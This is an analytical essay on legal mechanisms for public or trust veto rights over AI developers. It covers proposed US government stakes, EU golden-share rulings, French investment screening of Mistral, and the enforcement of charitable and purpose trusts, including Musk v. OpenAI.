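In the United States, most of the discussion about AI developers has concerned money. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Sam Altman had suggested giving the government 5% of OpenAI. Avcioglu values that stake at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman proposed that other leading American developers give up stakes of the same size, and that a government vehicle hold them all. Possible participants included Anthropic, Google and Meta, but it was unclear whether any would agree.

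Senior officials had already discussed what to do with such shares. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported in June that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted to use them to fund Trump Accounts, which are government investment accounts for children. Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The talks were at an early stage, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coolly.

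Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more ambitious bill that summer, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would claim half of every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, from developers to chipmakers, and aims to make annual payments to every American. *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026) describes the mechanism as a one-time 50% tax paid in stock. Before the bill was introduced, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reported that the government would receive voting shares and equal representation on each board.

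Wu's Lawfare article compares ownership mechanisms by whether they redistribute AI's economic gains and whether they strengthen public oversight. The proposals look very different on these two tests.

| Proposal | Stake | Votes | Power to stop a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 5% of each leading developer | Not reported | None reported |
| Bessent | No size agreed; would fund Trump Accounts | Not reported | None reported |
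| Lutnick | No size agreed; would go to a public fund | Not reported | None reported |
| Sanders | 50% of each covered company | Yes, with equal board representation | Half the votes could block mergers and charter changes |

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, S. Yash Kalash (2026) of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, suggests that governments could take small non-voting stakes or warrants in developers that benefit from public support, to be held by a separate fund. The proposal deliberately leaves out government control.

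Even if Altman's proposed 5% government stake carried ordinary votes, it could not block anything by itself under Delaware's default thresholds. The government could not use it to choose OpenAI's directors either, because the Foundation appoints them all. If the Foundation still held 26% before OpenAI issued new shares to create the stake, its holding would fall to 24.7%, but its special rights would stay the same.

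The Sanders bill would be far more disruptive. Equal board representation would conflict with the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint every director and with the Anthropic trust's right to elect four of seven. If Anthropic added seven public directors, the trust would elect four of fourteen and lose its majority. The public directors could block any proposal put to a board vote by forcing a tie. They could stop a model release this way only if the company required board approval for it.

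### Does the government have the authority?

A government needs a law that lets it hold veto rights. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had acted unlawfully when he seized the country's steel mills. The recent deals differ because the companies agreed to them, at least formally.

No single American statute covers the equity stakes the government has taken so far. Lawfare explains that the administration seems to rely on broad wording in several laws. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets CFIUS enter into or impose "any agreement or condition" to reduce a national security risk, and does not exclude a golden share. Another part of the Act, which supports industrial capacity, seems to cover the MP Materials deal. The law that funds chip manufacturing neither authorises nor forbids equity stakes. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more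 than 40 companies* reports that analysts consider the legal authority for many of these deals untested.

An AI developer would be a harder case, because section 721 applies only to foreign transactions. A large investment by a Gulf state's fund might qualify, but any condition CFIUS imposed would have to address a risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction". CFIUS could easily justify a veto over moving the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) abroad, but would have more trouble justifying one over every model release, since a dangerous model would pose a risk even without the foreign investor.

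If the stake were a voluntary gift, Congress would not need to approve money to buy it, but an agency ordinarily needs legal authority to accept gifts too. Lawfare also mentions the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which requires specific authorisation before an agency acquires a corporation to act as an agency. The Act might restrict majority stakes but looks less relevant to a 5% holding. Congress could settle most of these questions by statute. In June, Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this kind of public stake existed.

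Courts may get few chances to rule on government stakes in companies. A company that agreed to a stake is unlikely to sue over it, and section 721 bars courts from reviewing the president's finding of a security threat. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), however, a federal appeals court allowed a company to challenge the process, holding that an affected party must be told of the action, shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to answer it. According to the *Harvard Law Review* comment, the US Steel golden share would survive such a challenge.

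### Takings and unconstitutional conditions

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a programme requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking. A law that simply required AI developers to hand over stock would face a similar argument. Framing the demand as a tax, as Sanders does, may help, because courts do not normally treat taxes as takings. But the Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, and opponents would probably argue that a tax on stock is direct.

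A compulsory veto with no economic value is harder to classify. The company would keep all its shares and profits but lose some freedom to use its property. Courts usually judge such restrictions by weighing their economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A veto over exceptionally dangerous models would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one over every business decision.

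A government veto can raise constitutional problems even if the company agrees to it. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government sometimes cannot require a company to give up a right in return for a benefit, even if it could refuse the benefit altogether. The *Harvard Law Review* comment found no such problem at US Steel, because none of the listed vetoes appeared to affect a substantive constitutional right that the Supreme Court has extended to corporations. If officials had instead offered to lift the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models in return for a veto over what future models could discuss, Anthropic could have argued that the government was using export controls to gain a power over speech that it could not impose directly.

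### Speech and state action

That argument would depend partly on whether a model's output counts as speech under the First Amendment. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that its chatbot's output was speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), however, the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expressive, which somewhat supports treating model output as speech. A developer could argue that it makes similar choices when it trains a model to answer in a particular way.

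A veto over a release would also resemble a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. The reason for the refusal would matter. Officials who refused to approve a model because it could break into power stations could say they were controlling a dangerous capability, but refusing because its output criticised the president would be punishing a viewpoint. The charter can reduce this risk by limiting the veto to measured capabilities, as the model clause for a veto share does.

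The Constitution generally restrains governments and not private companies, so a developer can ban a user for political views even where a public agency could not. A company can lose that freedom if it becomes part of the government. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the passenger railway Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes. Congress had created it by special law to pursue public goals, and the government kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

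US Steel does not fit that description, because the government appoints one director and did not create the company. An AI developer with a single public veto share would not fit it either. Even the equal board representation in the Sanders plan falls short of a majority, though plaintiffs would argue that it is enough. A private company's decision can also count as state action if the government compels it. Whatever the company's status, an official who refuses consent acts for the state and must respect the Constitution.

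### The case for and against a public veto

Supporters of a public veto can point out that voters can replace a government, whereas Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. An elected government also has a better claim than a private trust to decide which risks the whole public should bear. Wilkins and Tucker make a related case for public ownership in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), arguing that critics of government stakes overlook the civic benefits of such stakes.

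But an election is a poor way to review a decision about one model, especially if the government never explains it. A law could require the government to publish its reasons for each refusal, with a delay for classified information, and Congress could review them. Some oversight may already be coming. CBS News reports that Democrats, who won control of Congress in the 2026 elections, were expected to investigate the government's equity stakes.

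The security argument for a government veto is that the government knows things a company does not, such as which hospitals or power companies a foreign state is trying to attack. The *Harvard Law Review* comment adds that a golden share is more flexible than a fixed ban, because the company can try to persuade the government to consent. This could be useful for AI, where a list of prohibited capabilities soon goes out of date. But the June directive showed that the government can intervene without a share. A licensing law that applied to every developer, with published standards and a right of appeal, could give it much of the same flexibility.

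Critics worry most about political interference, and Granite City gives them some evidence. Keeping 800 people in work at an Illinois plant may help national security, but it is also popular with voters. A president with a veto over model releases might delay one before an election or demand friendlier answers about his policies. He would not necessarily need a share to exert such pressure. The government owned no stake in Nvidia, but in November 2026 the company's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after dismissing him over alleged misconduct, allegedly under intense White House lobbying, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

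A better-designed veto would go to an independent agency that has its own technical staff and can block only a narrow list of decisions. Its leaders would serve fixed terms, and the president could not remove them for refusing a request. However, American law gives presidents wide power over executive officials, so this independence might not survive a legal challenge.

The other main objection is that a government cannot fairly regulate a company it partly owns. Senator Angus King asked in *Debatable* whether officials would pass a regulation that reduced the profits of a company they held a stake in. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) points to Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. It argues that these stakes do not seem to have made the companies greener, and that dependence on them has held the government back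 from acting on climate change.

Under Altman's plan for equal stakes, the government would be less tempted to favour one developer over another, but it would still be tempted to go easy on all of them because it would gain whenever the whole industry grew. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* summarises Kalash's solution, which is to put the shares in a separate fund with limited votes and strong barriers against political control. This protects regulation from the government's financial interests but gives up most of the influence that a public veto is supposed to provide.

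A golden share with no economic value better avoids the financial conflict, because the government earns nothing when the company makes a profit. But it creates a different conflict, because officials who have approved a model share the blame if it causes harm and might then be reluctant to investigate. The government could reduce this problem by having one agency decide whether to consent and another investigate accidents.

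A public veto may also drive away investors. Reuben Miller, an analyst at Mergermarket, supported Nippon Steel's purchase but warned in Herald-Star (2025) that golden shares could deter foreign companies from investing in the United States, because they might have to accept the government as a partner. AI developers need enormous amounts of capital, so losing investors could harm them substantially. A narrow veto would probably deter investors less than a broad one, because they could estimate how often the government might use it.

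## European Union limits on vetoes held by states

A member state of the European Union could not simply copy the US Steel golden share. EU law guarantees the free movement of capital, and since 2002 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has struck down most of the states' special rights in companies that the European Commission has challenged. This rule restricts vetoes that states give themselves, but largely doesn't affect vetoes that private owners grant to a foundation.

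Article 63 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits all restrictions on capital movements between member states, and between member states and other countries. Older judgments cite this rule under earlier article numbers. Buying shares counts as a movement of capital, including when the stake gives the buyer a real say in running the company.

Suppose a Dutch company wants to buy 30% of a French one, and a French minister can veto the sale of the French company's main assets, whoever owns the shares. The Dutch company may invest elsewhere because the minister could override the influence it would be paying for. *EuGH C 98 01* (2003), the German text of a European Court of Justice judgment on British airports, treats this deterrent effect as a restriction even when the rules apply equally to everyone. The rules can be a restriction even if the state has never refused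 anyone. The Commission sued Belgium over its golden shares even though Belgium said it had never used them.

### The court's test

The test has six steps. Most of it comes from the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission v Belgium* (2002), and the rest comes from later judgments.

1. *State measure.* The right must come from the state acting as a public authority, for example through a statute or decree.
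2. *Restriction.* The right must be liable to deter investors from other member states or limit their part in running the company.
3. *Legitimate public interest.* The state must show a reason such as public security, which requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Economic aims do not count.
4. *Suitability.* The right must actually help to achieve that aim.
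5. *Proportionality.* It must go no further than necessary.
6. *Clear criteria and judicial review.* Companies must be able to know in advance when the state will intervene, and must be able to challenge it in court.

If the first two steps are not met, the right does not breach the guarantee. If they are, the state must satisfy the other four. A rule that openly treats foreigners worse is harder to defend, because the state can rely only on the exceptions written into the treaty.

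### Belgium and Portugal

Belgium created its golden shares by decree in 1994, in the pipeline company SNTC and the gas distributor Distrigaz. The energy minister had 21 days after receiving notice to oppose any sale, pledge or change of use of the companies' strategic assets that he thought would harm the national interest in energy. The government also placed two non-voting representatives on each board. They had four working days to ask the minister to annul a board decision that went against energy policy, and the request suspended the decision. If the minister did not annul the decision within eight working days, it became final.

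The court upheld the arrangement in June 2002, because Belgium needed secure energy supplies in a crisis and had limited its own powers. The companies did not have to ask permission, and the minister had to object within a strict deadline. He could intervene only over strategic assets and related management decisions, he had to give formal reasons, and courts could review his decisions. The Commission suggested long-term supply contracts or detailed rules for the industry instead. The court doubted that the contracts would let Belgium react quickly enough, and thought detailed rules might restrict the companies even more.

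The law firm WilmerHale (2002) points out another difference from the schemes that failed. Belgium could not oppose an investment in the companies or a transfer of their shares, so a foreign investor could buy either company without the minister's consent.

Portugal lost on the same day. A 1990 law and the decrees under it let the government cap foreign shareholdings in privatised companies, and investors needed approval to acquire more than 10%. According to the European Court of Justice's summary, the companies were in banking, insurance, energy and transport. The foreign caps were openly discriminatory. Portugal defended the approval rule by citing its financial interests and aims such as choosing a strategic partner and making industries more efficient. The court held that such economic aims cannot justify a restriction, so the approval rule failed at the third step.

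The court's adviser, Advocate General Dámaso Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer, had been more sympathetic to the states. According to the European Court of Justice's 2001 summary of his opinion, he argued that governments could organise the ownership of companies, particularly in strategic sectors, if they did not discriminate against other Europeans. The treaty leaves systems of property ownership to member states, but the court held that this does not exempt them from the rules on free movement, and that a state that privatises a company while keeping control over its buyers restricts the market it has opened.

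### The British airports

The UK argued instead that its golden share was ordinary company law. When it privatised its airports authority in 1987, it created a company called BAA and took a special share worth £1. The share carried no vote, but BAA needed the transport secretary's written consent to sell a designated airport, wind itself up or give up control of a subsidiary that owned one. BAA's articles of association also barred anyone from holding more than 15% of the voting shares.

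The government argued that British companies can issue many kinds of shares, and that investors have no right to demand shares with more power than the company has offered. It also argued that if the Commission could challenge this share, it could challenge any class with unusual voting rights.

In May 2003 the European Court of Justice rejected the argument because the restrictions did not come from the normal operation of company law. The Airports Act 1986 required the transport secretary to approve BAA's articles, so the state had used public authority to put the restrictions in them. The UK had chosen not to offer a public-interest justification, perhaps because a general 15% limit would have been hard to defend, so the court did not consider one. The UK gave up the share, and in 2006 a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA.

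The court decided a Spanish case on the same day. Its press release, *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003), explains that Spain could invoke public security for oil, electricity and telecoms companies but not for a tobacco company or an ordinary commercial bank. Although the scheme was limited to ten years, the court ruled against it even for the oil, electricity and telecoms companies because it left officials too much discretion.

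### Volkswagen

In the Volkswagen case, the state's power came from the rules for counting votes rather than from a special share. West Germany privatised the carmaker in 1960 after a dispute over who owned it. According to the German government, workers and unions gave up their claims in return for protection against a single dominant shareholder. The federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each kept 20% of the shares. The federal government later sold its stake, but Lower Saxony did not.

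When the Commission sued in 2005, it objected to three rules in the special law that governed Volkswagen:

- No shareholder could cast more votes than 20% of the capital carried, however many shares it owned.
- Decisions that normally need 75% of the capital represented at a meeting needed more than 80%.
- The federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board, which oversees the managers, as long as they owned any shares at all.

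The 80% rule guaranteed Lower Saxony a veto over changes to the articles and other major decisions. Under the ordinary 75% rule, its 20% stake would have been enough to block them only when less than 80% of the capital was represented at the meeting.

The cap on votes also gave Lower Saxony influence over ordinary decisions. Suppose a buyer owned 75% of Volkswagen, Lower Saxony 20% and small investors the other 5%. For every 100 shares, the cap would cut the buyer's votes from 75 to 20, leaving 45 in total. The buyer and Lower Saxony would each have 44.4% of the votes, so Lower Saxony could win an ordinary vote with the small investors' support, even though the buyer owned three quarters of the company.

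Germany argued that the law merely recorded a private bargain. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument in *EuGH C 112 05* (2007) because the parties could no longer change the bargain without a new act of parliament. Germany also pointed out that ordinary company law lets shareholders choose a threshold above 75%. The court answered that shareholders are free to decide whether to use that option, whereas parliament had imposed the 80% threshold on Volkswagen.

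The court considered the voting cap and the 80% rule together. According to its press release, *The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital* (2007), they gave the public shareholders considerable influence for a smaller investment than general law would require. The court also objected to the appointment rights, which gave the two governments a total of four seats when general law would have allowed them at most three. Germany said it was protecting workers, jobs and small shareholders, but could not explain why this required a state to have a permanently strengthened position in the company.

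Germany then repealed the cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80% rule. The Commission thought this was only partial compliance and asked for a fine of about €282,000 a day. The court dismissed the case in October 2013. Hamilton (2013) explains that the 2007 judgment had found a breach only in the combination of the 80% rule and the voting cap. That combination ended when Germany repealed the cap.

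In the 2013 case, the court had to decide only whether Germany had obeyed the earlier judgment. According to Agence Europe, the Advocate General pointed out that the case did not test whether the 80% rule would be lawful by itself. DW's *Court backs special law* therefore overstates the ruling when it reports that the law in its current form did not violate EU rules.

Nobody asked the wider question, and either answer was possible. Parliament still imposes the 80% rule, which still gives Lower Saxony a secure veto for less than the usual investment. However, any private investor with 20% gets the same veto, and a large buyer can now use all its votes. The Commission could have brought a new case, but its spokeswoman told Just Auto that "the issue is finished".

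Porsche's holding company has more than half of Volkswagen's votes, so it can win an ordinary vote alone. Under the surviving rule, however, it cannot change the articles of association if Lower Saxony objects.

### Rights that shareholders grant

Lower Saxony also got its board seats back in 2009, when Volkswagen's shareholders changed the articles to let the state appoint two supervisory board members as long as it owns at least 15% of the ordinary shares. German company law lets any company give a shareholder the right to fill up to a third of the shareholders' seats. The new right therefore looks much more like an ordinary agreement among owners than the old one did, although Lower Saxony is still a government. The Commission had also complained about the articles in the 2013 case, but the court refused to consider that complaint.

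The court can rule against a state's special rights even when they are written into a company's articles. In 2010 it ruled against Portugal's privileged shares in Portugal Telecom, which were in the company's articles, because the state had authorised the shares by law and then arranged to receive them. About a week earlier, Portugal had used them to block the sale of a Brazilian mobile business to the Spanish company Telefónica, which about 74% of the votes cast had supported. The sale went ahead within weeks at a higher price.

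The first step of the test requires a state measure, so a veto that private owners give to a private foundation normally falls outside it. The Dutch telecoms company KPN was protected by both a special share held by the state and an option held by an independent foundation. The court ruled against the special share in 2006, but the foundation kept its option and used it against América Móvil in 2013. European founders who want to protect an AI developer's mission therefore have much more freedom than their governments do. The court has applied some free-movement rules to powerful private bodies such as trade unions and could extend them to private vetoes, but it has not applied them to ordinary shareholder agreements.

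A foundation that a state creates is harder to classify. Suppose France set up and funded a foundation for safe AI and appointed its trustees, and a developer then gave the foundation a veto over any sale. The veto would come from a private contract, but the state would control the foundation that held it. In a 1982 case about a campaign to buy Irish goods, the court held Ireland responsible for the acts of a private company because the government chose its management committee, funded it and set its aims. The case concerned trade in goods, but the same reasoning would probably apply to investment.

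The foundation would be safer if independent people chose the trustees, its money came as an endowment that ministers could not withdraw, and the developer was free to refuse. If a statute required the developer to grant the veto, the veto would be a state measure under the Volkswagen judgment, whoever the trustees were. Official pressure could also be a problem. The OpenAI Foundation gained some of its consent rights through negotiations with two US state attorneys general. If a European regulator had demanded such rights before approving a restructuring, an investor could argue that the regulator had created them.

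### A French veto over Mistral

Mistral, the best-known European developer of large language models, is based in Paris. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML agreed to invest €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company. The free movement of capital protects investors like ASML, so a new public veto over Mistral's sale or relocation would have to pass the court's test.

France lost a similar case over the golden share it took in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine in 1993. The economy minister had to approve any holding above a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company, and could oppose the transfer of majority stakes in four subsidiaries (Mondaq, 2002). The court accepted that France had a legitimate interest in its oil supply. But investors could not tell from the decree when the minister would refuse, and European Sources Online's *European Court of Justice rules on ‘golden shares’*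 (2002) quotes the court's criticism of "such a case of wide discretionary power".

One possible veto over Mistral would require the minister to approve any sale or move, and would let him refuse in the national interest. Another would let him oppose the transfer of listed defence systems, or of the model weights they depend on, if it would seriously threaten national security. Under this second veto, he would have to act within 21 days, give written reasons and defend them in court.

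| Step | General approval | Narrow right to oppose |
|---|---|---|
| State measure | Yes | Yes |
| Restriction | Yes | Yes, though a smaller one |
| Legitimate interest | Doubtful if the aim is to keep a successful company French | Strong for systems that the armed forces use |
| Suitability | Uncertain, because researchers can leave without a sale | Good for equipment, weaker for weights that someone has already copied |
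| Proportionality | Poor, because it covers every buyer | Better, because it covers listed assets |
| Criteria and review | Fails, as at Elf-Aquitaine | Probably passes, as in Belgium |

The result depends heavily on what Mistral does. A model that writes office emails is more like the Spanish bank's services than a gas pipeline, and France could not rely on public security merely because the technology is important to the economy. France would have a much better case for a model that the armed forces or hospitals could not quickly replace.

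Relocation also involves the freedom of establishment, the right of companies to set up in another member state. In a 2017 case about the Polish company Polbud, the court held that this freedom covers moving a company's registered office to another member state even if its business stays where it is. France would therefore struggle to defend a veto over a company moving its registered office to the Netherlands while keeping its laboratory in Paris. It could more easily defend a veto over transferring sensitive work to a country outside the EU.

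A veto over releases would face another obstacle, because the EU's AI Act already sets common rules for putting AI models on the market. The Commission made a similar argument against Belgium, based on a new gas market directive. The deadline for applying that directive had not passed, so the court did not have to decide whether common European rules still allowed the golden share. The AI Act leaves national security to member states, so France would again have to show a real security reason for the veto.

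### France's special shares and investment screening

France has a general law on special shares, a 2014 ordinance that it broadened in 2019. The government can convert one of the state's ordinary shares into a special share if the country's essential interests in public order, public health, public security or national defence require it. The share's rights must be necessary and proportionate, and can include approval of large shareholdings, a non-voting representative on the board, and a power to oppose the transfer of sensitive assets. The last two closely resemble rights in the Belgian scheme.

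The law probably does not cover Mistral. It applies to companies in which the state already has an interest, defined largely by the state's holdings around 2018, five years before Mistral was founded. To get a share with special rights in Mistral, the state would need Parliament to extend the law or would have to negotiate with the company. It negotiated such a share in 2024 with the technology group Atos, which gave it a preferred share with special governance rights in Bull, the Atos subsidiary that makes supercomputers. A company that badly needs the state's help may agree to such terms quickly, but the more the state relies on its public powers to obtain them, the more the share looks like a state measure.

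France can also use foreign investment screening to stop a sale without owning any part of the company. A foreign buyer needs the economy minister's approval to take control of a French company in a sensitive field, which can include AI research. Buyers from outside the EU also need approval when they pass 25% of the votes, or 10% in a listed company. ASML's stake of about 11% in an unlisted company would not by itself have required approval, but a full takeover by ASML could. The minister can attach conditions, such as keeping sensitive work in France, and a deal that goes ahead without approval is void.

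The EU is making the screening of foreign investments more uniform. Under a 2019 regulation, member states share information about these investments but can choose whether to screen them. In December 2025 the Council and the European Parliament agreed on a replacement that requires every member state to screen investments in certain fields, including some AI technologies. It also covers buyers inside the EU that are controlled by someone outside it. The new regulation applies 18 months after it enters into force.

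Screening decisions still have to respect free movement. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for stopping a foreign-owned Hungarian company from buying a quarry business. Hungary said it was protecting the supply of gravel, sand and clay for construction, but the court did not accept that the purchase posed a serious enough threat to public security. Wanting Mistral to stay French would therefore not be a good enough reason for a minister to block a German purchase of the company.

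| | Special share | Investment screening |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | One at a time, usually where the state has a stake | Any company in a listed field |
| What triggers it | A decision on the share's list | A foreign purchase above a threshold |
| A French buyer | Can be covered | Normally not covered |
| A move abroad with the same owners | Can be covered | Covered only if an earlier approval forbade it |
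| Main risk under EU law | Too much discretion over investors | Weak security reasons, especially against EU buyers |

France already has most of the power that a special share would give it over a sale of Mistral to an American or Chinese buyer. It could approve the purchase on condition that the model weights and the research team stay in France, much as the US government attached conditions to the sale of US Steel. It would have no chance to set such conditions if Mistral's existing owners decided to move the work out of France themselves.

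## Who can enforce the rights, and the rules for charities and trusts

A French minister can rely on the law to void an unapproved takeover, but a private trust or charity usually has to ask a court to enforce its rights. If it chooses not to, only a few other people can sue in its place, and members of the public almost never can.

### The holder's own remedies

A right to appoint directors is the easiest to enforce. Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law lets any stockholder or director ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds a board seat, and the court hears these cases quickly. If Anthropic's board refused to seat a director whom the trust had elected, the trust could use this procedure even though it owns only one share.

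If a company issues shares without a consent that its charter requires, the new shares are normally void. However, sections 204 and 205 let the company ratify a defective act or ask the court to validate it. These sections exist mainly to repair honest mistakes, such as a missing board resolution.

In *Nguyen v. View* (2017), the glass company View went ahead with a funding round even though a founder who held most of the common stock had refused consent. View raised hundreds of millions of dollars in later rounds, then tried to ratify the first one. The Court of Chancery did not allow this because the founder's refusal was deliberate. The legislature changed part of the court's reasoning in 2018, but judges can still reject a validation request because consent was deliberately refused. A trust that objects should therefore do so in writing, because a company can more easily present silence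 as an oversight.

A holder whose rights come only from a contract normally has three years to sue over a breach. Delaware lets the parties to a written contract involving at least $100,000 agree on a longer period, up to 20 years, which would suit a body meant to outlast several boards. The extra time would not help with a model release, because a court has to stop a release before it happens.

The holder may also decide not to sue. Other stockholders generally can't force it to use a veto, and if it consents to a step, there is no breach for anyone else to challenge. At OpenAI, most of the people who would decide whether the Foundation sues the company are also company directors.

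One of the Foundation's other directors might be able to sue in its place. Under section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, a charity's directors, officers and members can sue over a breach of charitable trust, as can the Attorney General and anyone he authorises. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that directors who sue do not lose the right to continue the case merely because their colleagues do not re-elect them. These rules could help Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, but the Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit and a court might apply Delaware's rules instead. At a trust, a trustee can ordinarily sue the other trustees.

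### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Section 367 allows a lawsuit over a PBC's balancing duty only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

OpenAI is not yet listed, and at its reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, the 2% stake needed to sue over the balancing duty would be worth about $25 billion. Few investors could reach that, even by pooling their shares. Anthropic is listed, so its plaintiffs need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. The trust's one share meets neither test, because it is far less than 2% and has no market price. The trust could sue to protect its own charter rights, but on a plain reading of the statute it could not sue over the balancing duty without help from other stockholders.

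Plaintiffs who own enough shares still have to overcome the safe harbour in section 365, which protected the directors in the MPower case. Under that section, a failure to balance is not disloyalty or bad faith if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. Most charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a successful plaintiff would often get a court order but no money, and so few lawyers will take such a case on contingency.

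Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the two Attorneys General, called the duty to the public benefit "toothless in practice" and noted that no reported case had enforced it since Delaware created public benefit corporations (PBCs). The 2026 MPower case did not change this, because the stockholders in that case wanted a better price.

OpenAI's charter may give stockholders another way to sue. Section 367's 2% threshold applies only to suits over the balancing duty, and on safety questions the charter replaces that duty with a rule that directors consider only the mission. A stockholder with a single share could argue that the threshold does not apply to a breach of that rule. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

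Stockholders can also vote to end the balancing duty. Delaware dropped its two-thirds requirement in 2020, so a majority of the outstanding stock can now approve a board proposal to give up PBC status, unless the charter requires more. At Anthropic, the founders' special share might supply that majority by itself, so the main obstacle would be the directors the trust elects.

### Attorneys general

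A charity's beneficiaries are the public, or a large part of it, so no individual has an obvious right to sue when the charity's directors misuse its assets. State law gives responsibility for enforcement to the Attorney General, who can investigate a charity, sue to stop a transaction or recover money, and seek the removal of directors or trustees.

This authority can determine whether a charity sells a company it controls. In 2002 the charitable trust that funds the Milton Hershey School, which held about 77% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey, looked for a buyer for the company. Pennsylvania's Attorney General argued that a sale would hurt the town of Hershey, and a court temporarily barred the trust from selling without the court's approval. The trust then turned down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley. The Attorney General was running for governor and the sale was unpopular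 in the town, so the case also shows how politics can affect the use of this power.

At Hershey, the Attorney General could act because the charity itself was about to sell its shares. An attorney general has much less control over decisions made inside a company the charity controls. Not For Private Gain explained the difference when OpenAI was planning its restructuring. The nonprofit then managed the for-profit company directly, so an attorney general who could hold the nonprofit's board to its mission could also reach the company's decisions. Once the company had its own board, an attorney general could only make the nonprofit use whatever rights it had kept.

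Even a right to dismiss every director may not be enough. The letter pointed out that the replacements would owe the same duties as their predecessors and might feel bound to make the same choice. It proposed that the company's charter put the mission first, and that either the nonprofit get stronger powers or the charter name another independent enforcer. OpenAI later put the mission first, but only on safety and security questions. It also signed a memorandum that gives California some contractual rights, such as advance notice of certain changes.

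An Attorney General can sue the company directly if it breaks a law that applies to businesses generally, as California did in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework. The new framework mostly covers models used outside the company and omits the promise to stop developing a model assessed as having critical capabilities. Under SB 53, California can seek penalties if OpenAI violates the new framework, but the older one, in which OpenAI promises more, is harder to enforce.

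### Purpose trusts that are not charities

The Attorney General's authority over charities may not cover Anthropic's trust, because a purpose trust doesn't have to be charitable. Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code assigns enforcement to a person named by the trust's terms or by the Court of Chancery, and gives the public no general right to sue. If the trust had no enforcer, a citizen might ask the court to appoint one, but would probably have to show a closer interest in the trust than the general public has.

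Much then depends on who can enforce the trust under its terms. An earlier Anthropic charter gave this power to the company and certain long-standing stockholders. They have good reason to sue trustees who exceed their powers, but much less reason to sue trustees who are too reluctant to use them, since those trustees don't interfere with the company or its stockholders. A better choice would be an outsider with a budget and a duty to report, such as a retired judge or a university.

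An Attorney General could still argue that the trust is charitable in substance. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, treats a purpose as charitable if achieving it benefits the community, and "the long-term benefit of humanity" seems to qualify. The counterargument is that the trust's only known asset is a share in a profit-making company, and that its creators chose a form with its own enforcement rules.

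### Donors and founders: *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best recent guide to what donors can enforce. Musk gave the nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in a federal court in California, claiming, among other things, that they had breached a charitable trust by turning the organisation into a closed, profit-seeking business. He wanted the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to join him. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Musk named Bonta as a defendant because Bonta had not responded.

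In that order, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she thought it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. But she accepted that if they had, Musk could sue as the settlor, the person who created the trust.

She gave her reasons in a January 2026 ruling, which FindLaw reproduces as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Until 1964 only the Attorney General could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's Supreme Court then allowed suits by trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest", partly because leaving all enforcement to the Attorney General had proved impractical. It was much less worried about harassing lawsuits from the few people responsible for running a charity than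 from the general public. In 2005 a California appeal court let a donor sue over a professorship it had endowed at UCLA, and the Restatement now lists settlors among those who can sue.

OpenAI objected that Musk had not given it the money himself. He had used a fiscal sponsor, which collected gifts before OpenAI had its tax exemption, and later donor-advised funds, which legally own the money but take the donor's advice on where to send it. The judge held that this did not remove his standing, since he had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so. She wrote that a contrary rule would leave many charitable trusts with less enforcement.

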